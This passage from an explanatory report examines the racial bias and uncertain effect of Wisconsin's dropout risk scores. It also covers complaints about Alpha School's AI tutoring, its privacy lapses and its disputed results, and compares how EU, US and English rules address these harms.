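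Perdomo and colleagues also found that the scores were too pessimistic for everyone, but more so for white students. Among students whose real chance of graduating on time was 80%, white students had scores of about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that helped students with the lowest scores first would therefore have reached white students before equally at-risk students of colour.

Both problems can exist at once, and which matters more depends on how schools used the label. If it led staff to expect less of a student, the false alarms did more harm, and these fell most heavily on Black and Hispanic students. If it led to tutoring and counselling, the greater injustice was that students of colour had to be at higher risk than white students to get the same priority.

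### Whether the predictions helped anyone graduate

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels affected graduation rates by comparing students on either side of the cut-off. A student whose score plus margin of error came to 78.4 got a high-risk label, while one who reached 78.6 got a moderate one. Students this close to the cut-off were otherwise almost the same, so a sudden jump in graduation rates there would have to come from the label and whatever schools did about it. Researchers call this method a regression discontinuity design.

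Among 1,888 students close to that cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect or slightly reduced that chance. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, with similar uncertainty. The Markup quoted an earlier draft that reported no effect on students labelled high risk. The published estimates are too uncertain to show either that the label had no effect or that it helped. They also apply only to students near the cut-off, so they don't measure the effect on a student with a score of 30.

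Perdomo and colleagues found that facts about a student's school and district, such as its size, budget and average income, predicted dropout nearly as well on their own as when combined with the student's test scores, absences and discipline record. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Sending help to such schools would have reached students at least as suitable for it, without giving any child a risk score. The researchers caution that this may not hold in places less segregated by income than Wisconsin.

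One of the two students in The Markup's article, who held three jobs and was president of the school's Black Student Union, objected to the words "high risk" because "it doesn't motivate them to graduate". Such a label can discourage students even if it is statistically sound, and students who don't know about it can't challenge it.

On 12 October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction took the scores off its dashboards. In a letter to districts, the department called this a pause while it explored tools that would meet schools' current needs, and did not mention race or errors. The department's page still describes the system's future as under evaluation.

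A DEWS score came out only twice a year, drew on the previous year's records and counted things that no student can change, whereas a tutor can correct its estimate of a skill after the student's next answer. An AI tutor that took a label like this from the school's records would bring the same defects into every conversation.

### Close monitoring at Alpha School

Alpha School, an American private school chain, depends on tutoring software more than almost any other school. Children spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects from what the company calls an AI tutor, and the rest of the day on projects and life skills. Adults called guides motivate them but mostly do not teach. Tuition runs from $10,000 to $75,000 a year. The software tracks progress daily, and children earn rewards for meeting targets.

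Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson's 2026 CNN report, *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, describes complaints from about half a dozen families after some children at the company's campus in Brownsville, Texas, fell short of those targets in 2023–24. Some parents told a town hall meeting that children were staying up late or logging extra hours to improve their numbers, sometimes in tears. One mother withdrew two daughters who had met their targets on paper, and said their public school then found them behind. Another parent, whose three children still attend the Brownsville campus, said the youngest's reading had improved rapidly within weeks and that recent changes to the apps had reduced stress.

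Alpha denied any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that the Brownsville campus had since replaced its "confusing and ineffective" early model, and that judging the present schools by that model is unfair. The complaints show how a daily score can replace learning as the goal, which is a risk for any tutor that displays its estimates and attaches rewards to them. How many of Alpha's students feel this way can't be determined from the complaints.

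In 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, former employees and internal documents describe AI-generated lessons at Alpha School that sometimes did "more harm than good". Privacy International's summary of the investigation, *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, reports that the school also recorded videos of students working and stored them in a Google Drive folder that anyone with the link could open. Alpha told WFAE that it strongly disputes the claims about its technology and privacy practices (*Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students*, 2026).

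The company claims that its students learn twice as fast as others and score in the top 1% to 2% of the country. Scientific American reports that the company has not released the data behind such claims. The company compares its students with national averages on MAP, the test that Khan Academy used to place students in Tennessee. In CNN's report, Justin Reich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that this compares children at an expensive private school with children in every kind of public school. Children whose families can pay such fees and want this kind of schooling would probably score highly anyway.

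Results from schools with less selected students look very different. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with ProPublica, investigated two publicly funded charter schools that used Alpha's model. A company leader told state officials that at a struggling school in Austin, the share of students passing state exams had risen from a minority to between 50% and 60%. State figures show that the share reaching the lowest passing level rose from 19% to 21%, while the share at grade level fell from 10% to zero. In Arizona, the company had predicted that after a year 65% of students would be proficient in English and 60% in mathematics. Preliminary state results were 28% and 10%.

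These numbers contradict the company's forecasts, but they don't prove that its method teaches badly. The Austin school was failing before Alpha arrived, and students who choose a new online charter school may start a long way behind. A fair test would compare these students with similar ones elsewhere. Alpha declined to answer most of the reporters' questions, including those about test scores. Its spokesperson disputed earlier reporting by *Wired* on the Brownsville campus, and said the strongest evidence against that reporting involved children's private records.

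### What the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats some uses of AI in education as high-risk, such as systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A tutor that marks answers and uses the results to choose the next problem fits that description closely, while a chatbot that answers questions about a textbook and keeps no record of the student probably doesn't. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile individuals, so a tutor that builds a learner profile would find it hard to qualify.

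The Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A person who faces a significant decision based on such a system can also ask for an explanation. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed a new date of 2 December 2027. Students in Europe are therefore unlikely to have these protections before then.

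The ban on inferring emotions took effect much earlier, on 2 February 2025. Nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidance limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or typing rhythm. A tutor that uses a webcam to detect boredom is therefore illegal, but the ban does not cover one that infers frustration from the words "this is stupid", even if it puts the same kind of guess into the learner profile.

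Theft and careless sharing of student data come mainly under a separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose and gives people the right to see and correct what a company holds about them.

### American and English rules

Edmodo broke the main American rule on children's data, which was made under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The FTC tightened the rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. They may no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and they must have a written security program. They also need separate consent to share data with other companies unless the service depends on sharing it. The FTC does not count training an AI model as part of the service for this purpose. The rule now covers fingerprints, voiceprints and similar biometric data.

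COPPA protects only children under 13, so it excludes most secondary students, and it generally doesn't cover non-profit organisations. The FTC also did not adopt a proposal to write the conditions for schools' consent into the COPPA rule, so schools still rely on the agency's guidance.

A separate law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), covers school records. Parents, and students once they turn 18, may inspect the records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. A school normally needs consent to share records, but it may treat a software company as a "school official" if the company does work that staff would otherwise do and the school controls how it uses the records. Most tutors can get data this way without asking parents. Families can't sue under FERPA, and the government's main sanction, withdrawing a school's federal funding, is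 so drastic that schools have little reason to expect it.

FERPA might let a parent see a label such as "high risk" if the school keeps it in the student's record, but it is less clear that the parent could have it removed. The school could reply that the score accurately describes earlier students who resembled this one, 60% of whom graduated. Civil rights law bans racial discrimination by schools that take federal money. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) describes an argument by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that this law should protect students from systems like Wisconsin's but has not. One reason is that since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, individuals can sue under the main law on race only over intentional discrimination, which makes it hard to use against a program that wrongly labels more Black students.

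England instead has product standards for generative AI in schools, which the Department for Education first published in January 2025 and expanded in January 2026. They cover filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance. The newer parts deal with a tutor's effects on pupils' thinking and feelings. A product should give hints before full answers, avoid flattery and tricks that keep pupils online, and respond to signs of distress. The standards therefore address the answer-giving that hurt students' exam scores in the Turkish trial, which the American rules do not cover. But they are guidance for suppliers and schools and carry no fines of their own. Pupils whose data is stolen or misused depend on the UK's data protection law.

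The table sets the harms against the rules.

| Harm | European Union | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen records or excessive collection | Data protection law | COPPA under 13; FERPA for school records; some state laws | Data protection law and the product standards |
| A mistaken label | AI Act duties, expected from December 2027; right to correct data | A right to inspect and question school records | Right to correct data |
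| Guessing emotions from a face or voice | Banned in schools | No ban; consent needed for biometric data under 13 | No specific ban |
| Biased feedback | Possibly, through the AI Act's checks for bias | Civil rights law, if someone can prove intent | General testing, with no set comparison |
| A tutor that doesn't teach | Not covered | Not covered | Partly, through advice on hints and answers |

Biased feedback is the hardest of these harms to address through law. Privacy rules don't prevent it, because a company can obtain a student's race or first language with consent, store it securely and still produce a tutor that gives that student more praise and less criticism. Students are also unlikely to complain, since they seldom see the comments that others get. The AI Act's duty to check for bias comes closest to covering biased feedback, but it doesn't specify a profile audit, and a company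 could check that its tutor's marks are fair without comparing the comments. A regulator, or a large school district before it signs a contract, could close this gap by asking for the results of such an audit.

None of these rules requires evidence that students learn. In 2025, Texas turned down Alpha's application to run a charter school, partly because board members doubted its claims. Within a year, most of the company's private campuses in the state had qualified for publicly funded vouchers, the Texas Tribune found. Before admitting a school to the voucher programme, officials check that it operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for two years and gives its students a standardised test every year, but they do not check the test results.
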